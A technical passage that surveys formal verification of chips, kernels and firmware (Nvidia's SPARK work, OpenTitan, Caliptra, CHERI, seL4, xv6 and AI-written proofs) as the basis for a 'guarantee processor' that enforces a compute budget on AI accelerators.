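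The remark that security logic on these cores "appears to be formally verified" would be very good news if it applied to all of the firmware. It is based on a case study by AdaCore, *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*. AdaCore sells tools for SPARK, a programming language designed for formal verification, and Nvidia is its customer.

SPARK is a subset of Ada, a language for highly reliable software, and has no undefined behaviour. Programmers can attach a contract to each procedure, with a precondition that must hold when the procedure starts and a postcondition that must hold when it ends. The SPARK tools turn each contract, and each operation that could fail, into logical conditions. SMT solvers then try to prove these conditions for all inputs.

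The usual goal is to prove the absence of run-time errors, such as writing past the end of an array or storing a number outside the range of its type. The proof would fail for a parser that copies a 72-byte message into a 64-byte buffer, but it might succeed for the first version of the budget counter. If the counter is an ordinary Ada integer, the tools report overflow as an error. But Ada's modular types wrap round by definition, and the tools accept this by default. With a 64-bit modular type, a programmer could prove the absence of run-time errors for a counter that never refuses a request.

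A procedure that accepts every firmware signature as valid has no run-time errors either. To exclude such faults, the contract has to describe what the program should do. For the budget counter, it could be:

```
before:  counter <= LIMIT
after:   counter <= LIMIT, and
         if permitted:  counter = old counter + n
         if refused:    counter = old counter
```

A proof of this contract is the induction step of the budget theorem.

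### What Nvidia has proved

Nvidia first tried SPARK in late 2018, on two programs. One checks the code that runs on several other security processors, and the other changes the size of protected memory regions in a real-time operating system. A small team converted nearly all of the code from C in three months. AdaCore lists later uses, including boot ROM firmware, parts of a kernel that isolates programs, and integrity checks for the GPU's firmware image. Nvidia had more than 50 developers trained in SPARK by the second quarter of 2022, up from five at the end of 2018.

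Most of this work aims to prove the absence of run-time errors, and it covers functional properties only "in some cases". Cameron Buschardt, the Nvidia engineer responsible for an embedded operating system's architecture, requires proof that critical parts of the code match a model. Buschardt calls the first attempts to prove non-trivial algorithms "disastrous", but was later surprised by how much the team could prove.

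AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) summarises a talk that two Nvidia engineers gave at DEF CON. Nvidia had shipped more than a billion of these RISC-V cores by 2024. It uses SPARK only for selected modules, and SPARK code can call C or assembly. The tools prove that the call's precondition holds but assume its postcondition, which engineers have to test. For example, if the rule checker calls a C driver to fetch *n* and a buffer overflow in the driver overwrites the counter, the limit fails even though every SPARK proof succeeded.

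Petrie and Aarne's remark is therefore accurate for some of the security logic. AdaCore does not specify in either account which firmware on the GPU System Processor has functional contracts, or reproduce any of the contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the proofs establish.

The proofs also concern source code, and AdaCore's compilers have no correctness theorem like CompCert's. Ada compilers normally insert checks that stop a program if, for example, an array index is out of range. Buschardt's team left these checks switched off because it had proved that they would never fail. Leaving them off makes the code faster, but if a fault in C code or in the compiler violates an assumption of the proof, no check will stop the program.

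AdaCore also does not mention any proof about the cores' circuits. Nvidia has added its own extensions to RISC-V, including one that restricts which memory other devices can access. Verifying these cores would require a precise definition of the extensions as well as the official Sail model.

### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is a root of trust, the component on which a device's other security checks depend. When the power comes on, it runs code from read-only memory, checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, and starts that firmware only if the signature is valid. A guarantee processor needs a root of trust to ensure that it runs an approved rule checker.

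Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks with an OpenTitan chip were on sale. Nuvoton makes the chip, which uses the Earl Grey design. Google expected to deploy it in its data centres later in 2026. Manufacturers can build another version of OpenTitan, called Darjeeling, into a larger chip.

Engineers verify most of OpenTitan by simulation. Google reports running more than 40,000 tests a night, with coverage above 90%. Coverage is the share of the code and of the planned situations that the tests have exercised. High coverage is a good sign for ordinary use, but the tests can still miss bugs. For example, one permitted request and one refused request together exercise every line of the budget counter without revealing a comparison that treats very large numbers as negative.

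OpenTitan's engineers check some blocks formally. They write assertions about a circuit, such as that at most one device at a time has permission to use a shared connection, and a commercial model checker tries to prove them. According to OpenTitan's *RV_PLIC DV document*, they verify the interrupt controller, which passes signals from devices to the core, only this way. OpenTitan's *Hardware* lists both formal checks and simulation for the alert handler, which responds to signs of an attack. Another set of checks proves that the connections between blocks match the designers' list.

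The formal checks most relevant to a guarantee processor concern deliberate faults, such as an attacker using a laser or a voltage glitch to change a number inside a circuit. To detect such changes, OpenTitan keeps two copies of some hardware counters and raises an alert if they differ. To verify the alert, engineers remove the counter from the model and let its outputs take any value. The model checker must then prove that an error signal from the counter always triggers an alert, whatever the rest of the circuit is doing.

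A budget counter built in hardware could use the same component. This check covers only the path from the error signal to the alert, so it does not cover a fault that changes both copies in the same way.

OpenTitan's main core, Ibex, has a much deeper proof, which lowRISC now reruns automatically as engineers change the core. lowRISC lists the exact configuration of Ibex as one of the proof's caveats, so a designer has to check that the chip uses the same configuration. The proof doesn't cover any of the firmware or the rest of the chip, including the memory controllers and cryptographic blocks.

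Resistance to physical attacks has to be tested in a laboratory. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested OpenTitan chips with Google and lowRISC. The institute exposed the chips' silicon, injected faults with lasers, and tried to extract keys through side channels. Its laboratory is certified at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, but the certificate does not cover OpenTitan. The institute does not report which attacks succeeded or how much effort they took, so its account is evidence of serious testing but not of how well the chips resist attack.

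OpenTitan's ownership transfer feature would have to change for the chip to enforce a usage limit. The feature gives the chip's owner control over its firmware updates, which Google reasonably presents as an advantage for customers. But a guarantee processor has to enforce the limit against its owner, so the parties who approve the rules would need to control the updates jointly.

### Caliptra

Microsoft says it established Caliptra with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. Caliptra is a root of trust that manufacturers build into a larger data-centre chip, such as a processor, a GPU or a storage controller. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the root of trust gives the chip an identity and receives measurements of the firmware at start-up. These are normally cryptographic hashes, which the device can later sign as evidence of which firmware it started.

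An inspector could use this evidence to confirm that a GPU had started with the approved budget counter. It would not show how much work the GPU did afterwards, because Caliptra is active only during start-up and updates, according to CHIPS Alliance. Caliptra 2.0 adds a microcontroller for the chip manufacturer's own firmware and uses a small kernel called Tock to isolate programs from one another. A rule checker could run on this microcontroller, but it would need access to the accelerator's data path.

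CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes verifying Caliptra 2.2 by constrained-random testing, in which a program generates many random but valid inputs. The tests cover Caliptra's RISC-V core, VeeR, and its blocks for encryption and random numbers. Caliptra's documentation index also lists proofs for the elliptic-curve cryptography block. Outside auditors have reviewed the circuit description, the boot ROM and the firmware.

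The firmware is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, partly by rejecting unsafe programs and partly by checking array bounds as the program runs. Rust does not prevent all logic errors. For example, its integers wrap round by default in an optimised build, so the first version of the budget counter would fail just as it does in C.

CHIPS Alliance reports that Google and Microsoft have committed to building Caliptra into their own cloud chips, and AMD into its server products. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists Caliptra and OpenTitan among the open-source projects Google uses in its security hardware and software. Nvidia is also a founder of the Caliptra project, but that alone does not mean its GPUs contain Caliptra.

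### CHERI-Mocha

lowRISC is combining parts of OpenTitan with a CHERI core that can run a full operating system. The design, CHERI-Mocha, builds on Darjeeling and uses CVA6-CHERI, a 64-bit core with a memory management unit. The British government funds the project, called COSMIC, which runs from November 2025 to March 2028 according to lowRISC's *CHERI-Mocha Secure Enclave*.

lowRISC's *A Linux-capable secure enclave chip design with CHERI* reports that CHERI-Mocha can already start a CHERI version of Linux on an FPGA. Woodruff (2026) reports in *CVA6 CHERI Performance* that the core has also run a CHERI version of seL4. On a guarantee processor, seL4 could isolate the rule checker from the network driver, and CHERI could protect the counter from the rule checker's parser. However, seL4's existing proofs do not cover the CHERI version.

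The finished design will have two copies of the core in lockstep. Both run the same instructions, and the circuit compares their results. This can reveal a glitch in one copy but not a design error. The proof against the Sail model is meant to find design errors. Ploix and van der Maas describe one bug in which an instruction gave a capability wrong bounds and another in which the core could carry out capability and jump instructions at the same time.

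That proof is still unfinished. OX-FV, a temporary laboratory at Oxford, planned to work on it from May to August 2026. Its researchers also started work on multiplication and division, which the CHERIoT-Ibex proof leaves out. lowRISC is looking for partners to manufacture the chip, according to its *CHERI Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open*.

OpenTitan's next chip is due to include the simpler CHERIoT, but in late November 2026 OpenTitan still listed the new memory system for CHERIoT at verification stage zero. CHERIoT adds little to the core's size. *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026) puts Ibex at the equivalent of 81,000 logic gates with RISC-V's ordinary memory protection and 90,000 with CHERIoT, an increase of 11%.

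### Deployed chips and deep proofs

The table compares these products with two designs that have deeper proofs.

| Design | Formal results | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's control cores | no run-time errors in selected firmware, some functional proofs | over a billion cores shipped by 2024 |
| OpenTitan (Earl Grey) | Ibex core compared with its instruction set, checks of some other blocks and of fault alerts | Chromebooks, with Google's data centres planned |
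| Caliptra | proofs listed for the elliptic-curve block | planned or used in data-centre chips |
| CHERI-Mocha | register results for some instructions | FPGA prototype |
| CHERIoT-Ibex | nearly all of the core compared with its instruction set | first commercial devices |
| Parfait's signer | whole device, including firmware and timing | research prototype |

One reason for this pattern is that a commercial chip needs features that make proofs harder. Parfait's signer, for example, uses a simplified Ibex, whereas Earl Grey contains USB, flash memory and dozens of other blocks that its manufacturer could not leave out to simplify a proof.

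OpenTitan best combines the two approaches, because its main core has an unbounded proof and the chip is already on sale. It is therefore a better starting point for a guarantee processor than Nvidia's cores, at least where the parties do not trust Nvidia. But somebody has to connect it to the accelerator, whereas Nvidia's GPU System Processor already has full access.

### Auditing a closed design

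If Nvidia put the budget counter on the GPU System Processor and proved in SPARK that the counter meets its contract, a government that suspected Nvidia of helping a rival would want to check the proof. It would need the source code and the contract to rerun the SPARK tools and see what was proved, because "verified" might mean only that the program has no run-time errors. It would also have to confirm that the machine code comes from this source and that the GPU runs only that machine code.

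Nvidia could show the code to inspectors under a confidentiality agreement, but that would not be enough to show that the limit holds. The core's circuit is also secret, and a hidden debugging feature in it could defeat the limit by writing to the counter's memory, without changing any firmware. If the chip accepts any firmware with Nvidia's signature, the company could also replace the verified program after the inspection.

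James Xu, who manages GPU software security at Nvidia, says that when auditors ask whether they must look for misused pointers and overflows, he tells them, "Don't bother." This advice is sensible for a customer who trusts Nvidia and SPARK, and it saves a lot of work. A distrustful government has no reason to accept the advice, because the government cannot repeat the proof itself.

Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be fully open source, even if the accelerator remains secret. With OpenTitan, any government can rerun the proof of the Ibex core with free tools and repeat laboratory attacks using the project's published test catalogue. Google points out that a government can also manufacture the chip itself. Its inspectors must still establish that the chips in a rival's data centre follow the published design, but they have a design to compare them with.

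## Whether the separate proofs fit together

A usage limit needs every layer to work, from the rule checker's source code down to the gates, but most of the existing proofs cover only one or two layers. The table compares them and includes a new result on PicoRV32, the smaller of the two processors in Parfait's devices. *QiMeng-TheoremV* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved in Lean that PicoRV32's circuit follows the official Sail model of RISC-V.

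"Proved" means a proof assistant checked the result, and "checked automatically" means a model checker or solver did. "Assumed" means a limit built on this candidate would depend on the layer even though no such result covers it. "Absent" means the result does not involve the layer.

| Candidate | Program meets its specification | Machine code matches program | Instruction set | RTL follows instruction set | Gates follow RTL |
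|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 on 64-bit RISC-V | proved | checked automatically | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Nvidia's SPARK firmware | checked automatically, in part | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| CompCert | absent | proved, down to assembly | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| CakeML, Pancake | absent | proved | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| xv6 | proved, for the machine code | absent | assumed | assumed | assumed |
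| Morello | absent | absent | proved | assumed | assumed |
| CHERIoT-Ibex | absent | absent | assumed | checked automatically | assumed |
| PicoRV32 | absent | absent | assumed | proved | assumed |
| Lamp controller | proved | proved | proved | proved | assumed |
| Silver with CakeML | proved | proved | proved | proved | assumed |
| Parfait's signer | proved | proved in part | assumed | checked automatically | assumed |

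Only the lamp controller and Silver have an unbroken proof from program to circuit description (RTL). Both proofs use the instruction set's definition as an intermediate step, so a mistake in that definition could not make the device misbehave. Morello's entry refers to a theorem about the instructions themselves. None of these results covers the gates, although chip designers routinely use automatic tools to check that the gates match the RTL.

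### Conditions for joining two proofs

Suppose one team proves that the budget counter's machine code obeys the limit on any processor with a property A. Another team proves that a core has a property G if its surroundings, such as memory and devices, have a property E. The limit then follows from this chain:

E ⟹ G ⟹ A ⟹ the limit holds.

The hardware team has proved the first implication and the software team has proved the last. Somebody still has to prove that G implies A and that E is true. Neither team needs these steps for its own theorem, so they are easy to overlook.

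G can fail to imply A because the two proofs cover different instructions. The CHERI Alliance lists multiplication and bit manipulation among the extensions that CHERIoT-Ibex implements, but the core's proof covers neither. If a compiler uses an instruction from either extension in the counter, the proof does not cover that step. A designer can prevent this by telling the compiler to avoid these instructions and then searching the machine code for any that remain.

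E, the requirement that each load return the value last stored at that address, is harder to establish. The counter's proof depends on it, but the CHERIoT-Ibex proof does not cover the memory's behavior. A third theorem, about the memory and its controller, has to prove it.

### Competing definitions of RISC-V

Both teams' definitions of RISC-V must also agree. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (Kan and Ertel, 2026) discusses two formal definitions: RISC-V International's Sail model and a specification that an MIT group derives from Haskell. Software translates both into Rocq, and nobody has verified the translations. The Sail model's repository, *Sail RISC-V*, lists exports to Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, and one to SystemVerilog that is still in progress.

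A faulty export can give the same Sail model different meanings in two proof assistants. In Sail, the expression "A and B" should skip B if A is false. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean, an AI agent noticed that the Lean export always ran both parts. If A is false and B changes a register, the two versions of the model end up in different states. A hardware proof in Lean and a software proof in Rocq could therefore both use the official model but rely on different behavior for the same instruction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have corrected the export.

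Kan and Ertel avoid translation by writing their definition of RISC-V directly in Rocq. They prove 131 lemmas about it and run the official RISC-V tests on a simulator generated from it, which exposed places where they had misread the standard. They then use the same definition for both software and hardware, proving that RISC-V code for an array access matches the compiler's intermediate code and that an arithmetic unit performs operations such as addition correctly. The unit is still far from a processor because it does not fetch instructions or access memory. Someone would also need to prove that their definition agrees with Sail's.

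The choice of proof assistant matters too, because Isabelle cannot directly use a theorem proved in Rocq. seL4's proofs are in Isabelle/HOL, and its machine-code decompiler is in HOL4. The lamp's proofs are in Rocq, and PicoRV32's are in Lean. To join results from different systems, someone has to redo one of the proofs or argue on paper that the two statements match. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's move to Lean shows that people can move even a very large proof to another system.

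### Memory and interrupts

Two definitions can agree on every instruction and still differ on what happens between instructions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their model of a whole computer by running 77 short programs on the QEMU emulator and, where the devices allowed, on a commercial RISC-V board and a simulation of the CVA6 core. They checked whether the model allowed each result and found 35 discrepancies. For example, in the original model all cores saw memory changes in the same order, but in QEMU they did not always do so.

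The board also kept executing old instructions after a program had overwritten them in memory, because its instruction cache still held the old copies. Only the instruction `fence.i` made it fetch the new ones. xv6 lacked this instruction in one place and could have run leftover instructions from an earlier program. If the update handler on a guarantee processor omitted `fence.i`, the core could keep running parts of the old rule checker after the handler had installed a new one. A proof based on a model without an instruction cache would not reveal this error.

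Another xv6 bug involved the bits in a page table that record whether a program has used a page. Under the RISC-V standard, a processor starts in a mode where it interrupts the kernel so that the kernel can update these bits, but QEMU starts in a mode where it updates them itself. The developers had tested xv6 only on QEMU, so the kernel had no code for the interrupts and would have failed on a processor that followed the standard.

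The Sail model itself was wrong about the same bits. When it updated them, it wrote back the whole page-table entry without checking whether the entry was still valid. If one core withdrew a driver's access to the counter's page while another core was updating that entry, the write could restore the driver's access. A circuit that followed the model exactly would have the same fault, and verifying the circuit against the model would not have revealed it.

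### seL4 on a verified core

seL4 asks much more of a processor than a bare program does. seL4's status page lists ports to 32-bit and 64-bit RISC-V, with multiplication, atomic instructions and virtual memory. The kernel runs in supervisor mode, a privilege level between ordinary programs and the firmware. In the 64-bit port, the MMU translates each address by looking it up in as many as three levels of tables.

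seL4's RISC-V proofs cover only the 64-bit version. Ibex, CHERIoT-Ibex, PicoRV32, Silver and the lamp's processor are all 32-bit cores without an MMU. Using 32-bit Arm, where seL4 has its most complete proofs, does not solve the problem. Researchers once verified the ARM6, a processor from the early 1990s, but seL4's verified configurations use the much later ARMv7 architecture.

Heiser predicted in his slides *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) that the instruction-set specification behind the machine-code check "will eventually link to verified hardware". In his blog post *seL4 is verified on RISC-V!* (microkerneldude, 2020), he bet that a verified RISC-V implementation was "only a few years away". He was right about small cores, but there still appears to be no verified core that can run seL4.

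The most advanced processor proof of 2026 does not change this. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (Lee and Kang, 2026) covers cores that can start an instruction ahead of earlier ones once its inputs are ready. The theorem holds for any number of cores and any register width, including 64-bit. But the design supports only the basic integer and atomic instructions, without `fence.i` or loads and stores smaller than a word, and its specification has no virtual memory or supervisor mode. Lee and Kang also replace the caches with an abstract description of memory, and they tested the finished design only on 32-bit programs.

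Work on more suitable cores continues. CVA6-CHERI has the required MMU, but its proof is unfinished. Herve (2025) is adding privilege levels and physical memory protection to a small core written in Kôika. Physical memory protection can restrict a program to certain addresses but does not translate them, so it cannot replace the MMU that seL4 needs.

A finished proof of CVA6-CHERI would still not connect directly to seL4's. seL4's proofs do not model the TLB, while the Sail model describes one particular TLB, with 64 entries and only one possible place for each translation. A core with a larger or more flexible TLB can be safe and still behave differently from this model. The hardware proof therefore needs a description that allows many kinds of TLB, and the seL4 proof must show that the kernel is safe with all of them. xv6's proof already includes the TLB, so it would be easier to connect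 to a verified core, but the proof does not establish confidentiality.

Heiser announced seL4's machine-code check for RISC-V in 2021, but the seL4 Foundation's list of verified configurations mentions such a check only for one 32-bit Arm configuration. A designer would have to confirm that the RISC-V check still succeeds for the current kernel.

### A CHERIoT core without seL4

A CHERIoT processor can separate the parser from the budget counter without an MMU, so this combination fits the verified hardware much better. But CHERIoT RTOS, which replaces seL4, does not yet have a complete proof.

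Even a finished proof of the operating system might not fit with the existing proof of the CHERIoT-Ibex core. The core's proof uses a definition of the instructions written in Sail, while Vijayaraghavan's planned proofs of the operating system and a new core share a definition written in Guru. A designer who wants the operating system's proof to apply on CHERIoT-Ibex would first have to show that the two definitions agree.

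The plan also includes a verified loader and a verified updater, which a usage limit would also need. The current operating system supports only one core, but Vijayaraghavan has proposed a way to extend it.

Rosemeyer's method runs the machine code on the circuit description itself, which avoids the mismatch between definitions, but it has produced only partial results for thread switching. *Verifying Secure Memory Compartmentalization in CHERI Processors at the RTL* (Mueller, 2026) also starts from the circuit, and its exhaustive proofs focus on security goals. These proofs could help establish that compartments are isolated, but not that the core calculates correctly.

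### One program on a bare core

The lamp controller and Silver avoid most of these mismatches because each project chose the program, the instruction-set definition and the circuit together. A budget counter built this way could check the interlock repeatedly for new requests and would need no operating system, virtual memory or interrupts.

It may now be possible to assemble such a device from separate projects. Cao and colleagues' agents proposed an intermediate model of PicoRV32 that completes one instruction per step, whereas the circuit takes several clock cycles per instruction. The agents tested candidate models on random inputs to discard bad ones quickly, then proved that the circuit matches the intermediate model and that the intermediate model matches Sail's model of RISC-V. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's framework for proofs about machine code also uses Sail and now runs in Lean. The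 proofs about the circuit and the proofs about machine code could therefore use the same definition of RISC-V in the same proof assistant.

Several gaps remain. Kaashoek and Zeldovich set up their model for a 64-bit computer with virtual memory, but PicoRV32 is 32-bit and has no virtual memory. The two projects would have to use the same version of Sail, with the corrected export to Lean. PicoRV32 handles interrupts in a non-standard way, so the counter would have to leave them off. Cao and colleagues found that the core's FENCE instruction violates the standard. FENCE keeps memory operations in order, and a programmer might put it between saving the count and sending permission, so the counter would have to avoid it or use a corrected core. The tools that translate the circuit and the Sail model into Lean stay in the trusted computing base.

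*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) extends a similar chain to a chip design submitted for manufacture. Lean checked the compiler, a small multitasking program and the generation of some circuit blocks. Solvers compared later versions of the design, down to the netlist. But in the design that Hickey first submitted in August 2026, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which each store one bit, came from descriptions that Lean had checked. These were in arithmetic blocks and the circuits that feed them. AI agents wrote the rest, including the RISC-V core, as ordinary RTL. Comparing the gates with this RTL can reveal translation errors but cannot show that the core executes instructions correctly.

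### Combinations without a joint proof

Engineers can run verified components together long before anyone connects their proofs. CHERI-seL4, a version of the seL4 kernel for CHERI processors, runs on Morello and 64-bit RISC-V. The Capable Hub's *seL4* page describes it as experimental and not formally verified. The release from the end of 2025 is based on a May 2025 development version of seL4, so it lacks later changes to the main kernel.

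The original proofs do not carry over because CHERI changes what the kernel's code means. A pointer grows from 64 to 128 bits and gains a tag, which changes the layout of the kernel's data. When seL4 switches threads, it must save and restore whole capabilities. A mistake there could give the network driver a capability that belongs to the rule checker. The proofs about the C code and the kernel's data structures would need revision to cover these changes.

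CHERI would still be useful for the programs that run on seL4 and for kernel code outside the proofs, such as the boot code. A designer therefore has to choose between a proved kernel without CHERI and an unproved kernel with it. For a guarantee processor with a small, fully verified rule checker, the proved kernel is probably better.

Google tried another combination with KataOS, an operating system for small machine-learning devices that it announced in October 2022. KataOS runs on seL4, and Google wrote most of the rest in Rust. Sparrow, its reference platform, was to combine KataOS with a RISC-V processor and a root of trust based on OpenTitan, much the same components that Aarne and Petrie suggest for a guarantee processor. However, the first public release ran on a simulated 64-bit Arm processor.

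The KataOS and Sparrow project continued under the name Open Se Cura. The list of known caveats in its copy of seL4 describes the proofs for RISC-V and for the mixed-criticality version as still in progress. The standard RISC-V kernel now has its proofs, but those proofs do not automatically cover an older copy or one with local changes. The project is a useful precedent for integrating the components, but it did not produce a theorem that covers the kernel, the Rust programs and the hardware together.

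### The speed gap

All the small verified cores are fast enough for the budget counter. Checking the accelerator's calculations is far more demanding. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one streaming multiprocessor, one of the many similar units that do a GPU's arithmetic. They count 192 of these units on a Blackwell chip, so rechecking one requires about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. They say existing processors could meet at least a minimal version of their requirements.

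Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, can perform about 4.5 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second. One part in 192 of that is 2.3 × 10^13. A core such as Ibex starts at most one instruction per cycle, so at 100 megahertz, the speed of Parfait's signer, it performs at most 10^8 operations per second, about 230,000 times fewer. It would need 65 hours to repeat what one streaming multiprocessor does in a second, even without counting the instructions that load the data. A clock speed of one gigahertz would reduce this to 6.5 hours. CHERIoT Platform's larger core, Kudu, can start two instructions per cycle, which would at best halve the time again.

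Splitting the guarantee processor in two, as in the design based on Parfait, avoids this problem. The small verified core that holds the counter and the signing key also chooses which calculations to recheck. A fast, unverified unit redoes them and returns its answers through a register, with no access to the core's memory or the interlock. A mistake by the fast unit may lead the core to accept a false result or refuse legitimate work, but it cannot change the count directly, so the theorem that *reported* work stays within the limit still holds. However, if the core relies on the fast unit to check that reports are accurate, a fault could let an owner hide work.

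Proofs could also cover parts of the fast unit. Cao and colleagues proved that several floating-point circuits and a matrix unit from NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator design, match high-level reference models. At one gigahertz, a unit as fast as Petrie and Aarne want would need about 11,700 multipliers, each with its own adder. One proof could cover all the identical multiplier-adder pairs, but the circuits that move data between them would need a separate proof.

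The small core can also check some results without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose the accelerator reports that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices A and B gives C. In a method from the 1970s by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, the core picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and tests whether

A(B*r*) = C*r*.

If C is wrong, one test detects the error with probability at least one half, and 20 independent tests all miss it less than once in a million. For *n* = 8,192, repeating the multiplication on the 100-megahertz core takes about 2*n*³ = 1.1 × 10^12 operations, or three hours. One test takes about 6*n*² = 4 × 10^8 operations, or four seconds. The B200 can do the multiplication in about a quarter of a millisecond, so the core could run one test on roughly one product in 16,000.

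The test is exact for whole numbers. With floating-point numbers, rounding depends on the order of the additions, so the core has to allow small differences. The core also has to choose products at random after the accelerator has committed to its results, because otherwise the owner could prepare correct answers for only the products that the core will test. Even then, the test covers only work that the accelerator reports, so it misses any calculation that bypasses the interlock.

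## How much work is missing, and whether AI can do it

A guarantee processor still needs either a verified core that can run seL4 or a verified operating system for a core like CHERIoT-Ibex. Most of the proofs that would join the layers are also missing. Earlier projects give an idea of how much effort such work takes by hand. In 2026, AI agents began doing much of this kind of work in far less time.

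### The cost of proofs written by hand

The seL4 team reported in 2009 that verifying the kernel had taken about 20 person-years. About 11 went into the proof itself, and the rest into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The kernel had some 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. With those tools, the team expected the proof of a similar kernel to take about six person-years. These figures cover only functional correctness on one Arm processor. The security theorems and the check of the machine code came later.

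Moving the proofs to another architecture takes less work than starting again, but it can still take years. On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft finished the proofs of functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. The company also worked on other projects during this time, so we can't calculate the effort in person-years from these dates.

Verifying new features also takes a lot of work. Proofcraft describes the proof of seL4's MCS configuration, which limits how much processor time each program gets, as "years in the making". The copy of seL4 in Google's KataOS project lists both this proof and the RISC-V proofs as in progress. The RISC-V proofs were complete by 2021, which suggests that the MCS proof took at least five years, though probably not of continuous work. Proofcraft now has to port the MCS proof to 64-bit Arm.

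Petrie and colleagues estimate that an open design for the whole guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. This figure probably excludes proofs, since the flexHEG papers set aside no effort for them. If proving one small kernel took as much work as seL4 originally did, it would add 20 person-years, about as much as the design itself.

### A kernel proved in 102 days

The best evidence that AI can change these numbers is the proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel from MIT. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 102 days, including the time to build their framework, which is little more than half a person-year even if both worked on it full time. AI agents wrote about 1.27 million of the 1.6 million lines, and tools generated the rest.

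The comparison with seL4 is not entirely fair. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are among the most experienced researchers in the field, and they built on the official RISC-V model and Iris, an existing logic for concurrent programs. Their theorem also leaves out confidentiality. But it covers eight cores, interrupts, boot code and the finished binary, all of which make a proof harder. The proof has about 240 lines for each line of xv6, ten times seL4's ratio. People could not realistically write and maintain that much proof by hand.

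The proofs for a guarantee processor will need maintenance because its firmware will change. A proof about a binary breaks whenever the compiler moves an instruction or chooses a different one. After each change to xv6, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Rechecking all of them takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Each party that signs firmware updates could therefore run the check itself, without trusting the AI that wrote the proof or the government that ran the AI.

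About 265,000 of the lines are not specific to xv6. They describe RISC-V instructions, address translation and the behaviour of arbitrary user programs, so a team verifying another RISC-V kernel could start from them.

### One person and a chip

Hickey tested how far one person could get with consumer subscriptions to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The project lasted five weeks, most of which went into number theory. The compiler, the small multitasking program and the chip design took seven days. Five long-running agents shared the work. One coordinated, and the others handled mathematics, the compiler, the circuits and the evidence. Hickey chose what to prove and decided major design questions, but reviewed no proofs and wrote no RTL.

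The proofs for the compiler, the software and the tools that process the circuit total roughly 22,000 lines of Lean, much less than xv6's. They also cover only a small part of the chip. A generator checked in Lean produced 12.9% of the logic cells in the final layout. The agents directly wrote the RTL for another 61.9%, including the unproved RISC-V core, and design tools inserted the rest to fix timing and distribute the clock.

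Anyone relying on the result has to trust Lean's proof checker, the statements of the theorems, and Yosys, the free tool that compares versions of the circuit. Three agents produced the hardware checks, which conflicted twice before the agents reconciled them. As of August 2026, Hickey knew of no public tool that could import arbitrary Verilog into Lean, so the hardware checks had to be done with solvers.

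Hickey's main claim is that verification now saves effort, because nobody could safely direct so much AI-written work without it. The project's records do not show whether this is true. The project measured how much verification added to the cost, but a repeat run changed the ratio by a factor of 52, and Hickey withdrew the figure the same day. Hickey is also a specialist who helped build a proof system in the 1990s, and does not claim that other people would get the same results.

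| Project | What was proved | People and time | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | C code of a kernel matches its specification | about 20 person-years | 200,000 |
| Morello (2022) | programs cannot forge hardware capabilities | 47 person-months, including preparation | 54,500 |
| xv6 (2026) | a whole system prints only what it should | two people, 102 days | 1.6 million |
| Hickey's chip (2026) | compiler, small multitasking program, some circuit generation | one person, seven days | about 22,000 |

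### Ordinary software

Much of a guarantee processor's firmware would be ordinary code, such as parsers and cryptographic libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from their compiled code. Anthropic did this with Theorem, a formal methods company, and also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). That averages almost 1.5 million lines per library, close to the size of the whole xv6 proof.

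These proofs cover RISC-V binaries that use musl, a compact version of the standard C library. Most people run the same libraries on x86 or Arm processors with the larger glibc. This limits the proofs' general usefulness, but a guarantee processor might well have a RISC-V core, and its designers can choose musl.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much that choice matters. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 began modelling 64-bit x86 programs on Linux in Lean in mid-September, with AI models doing part of the work. By the end of October they had a proof about every run of one complete program, including the start-up code from glibc. That code compares strings with a routine of 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because glibc selects a version optimised for the processor. On RISC-V, musl does the same job with 14 instructions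 and four jumps.

The theorem guarantees that if a run reaches the program's main function, it ends in a specified way. The program may still crash before that point. The theorem also assumes the exact processor model of the team's test machine, a single thread, and no outside interference. A budget counter with this kind of theorem might never start, but once started, it could not permit too much work.

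The most advanced AI result on circuits is still the PicoRV32 proof, which Cao and colleagues produced with agents. No one has yet shown that AI can verify the larger kind of core that seL4 needs.

Public money is also available. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a call for proposals from ARIA, the British agency that commissioned the flexHEG series. ARIA asks teams to use AI to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs, arguing that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". One funded project, Keystone, is working on the software that serves AI models to many customers from one GPU. A guarantee processor would fit the call's terms well.

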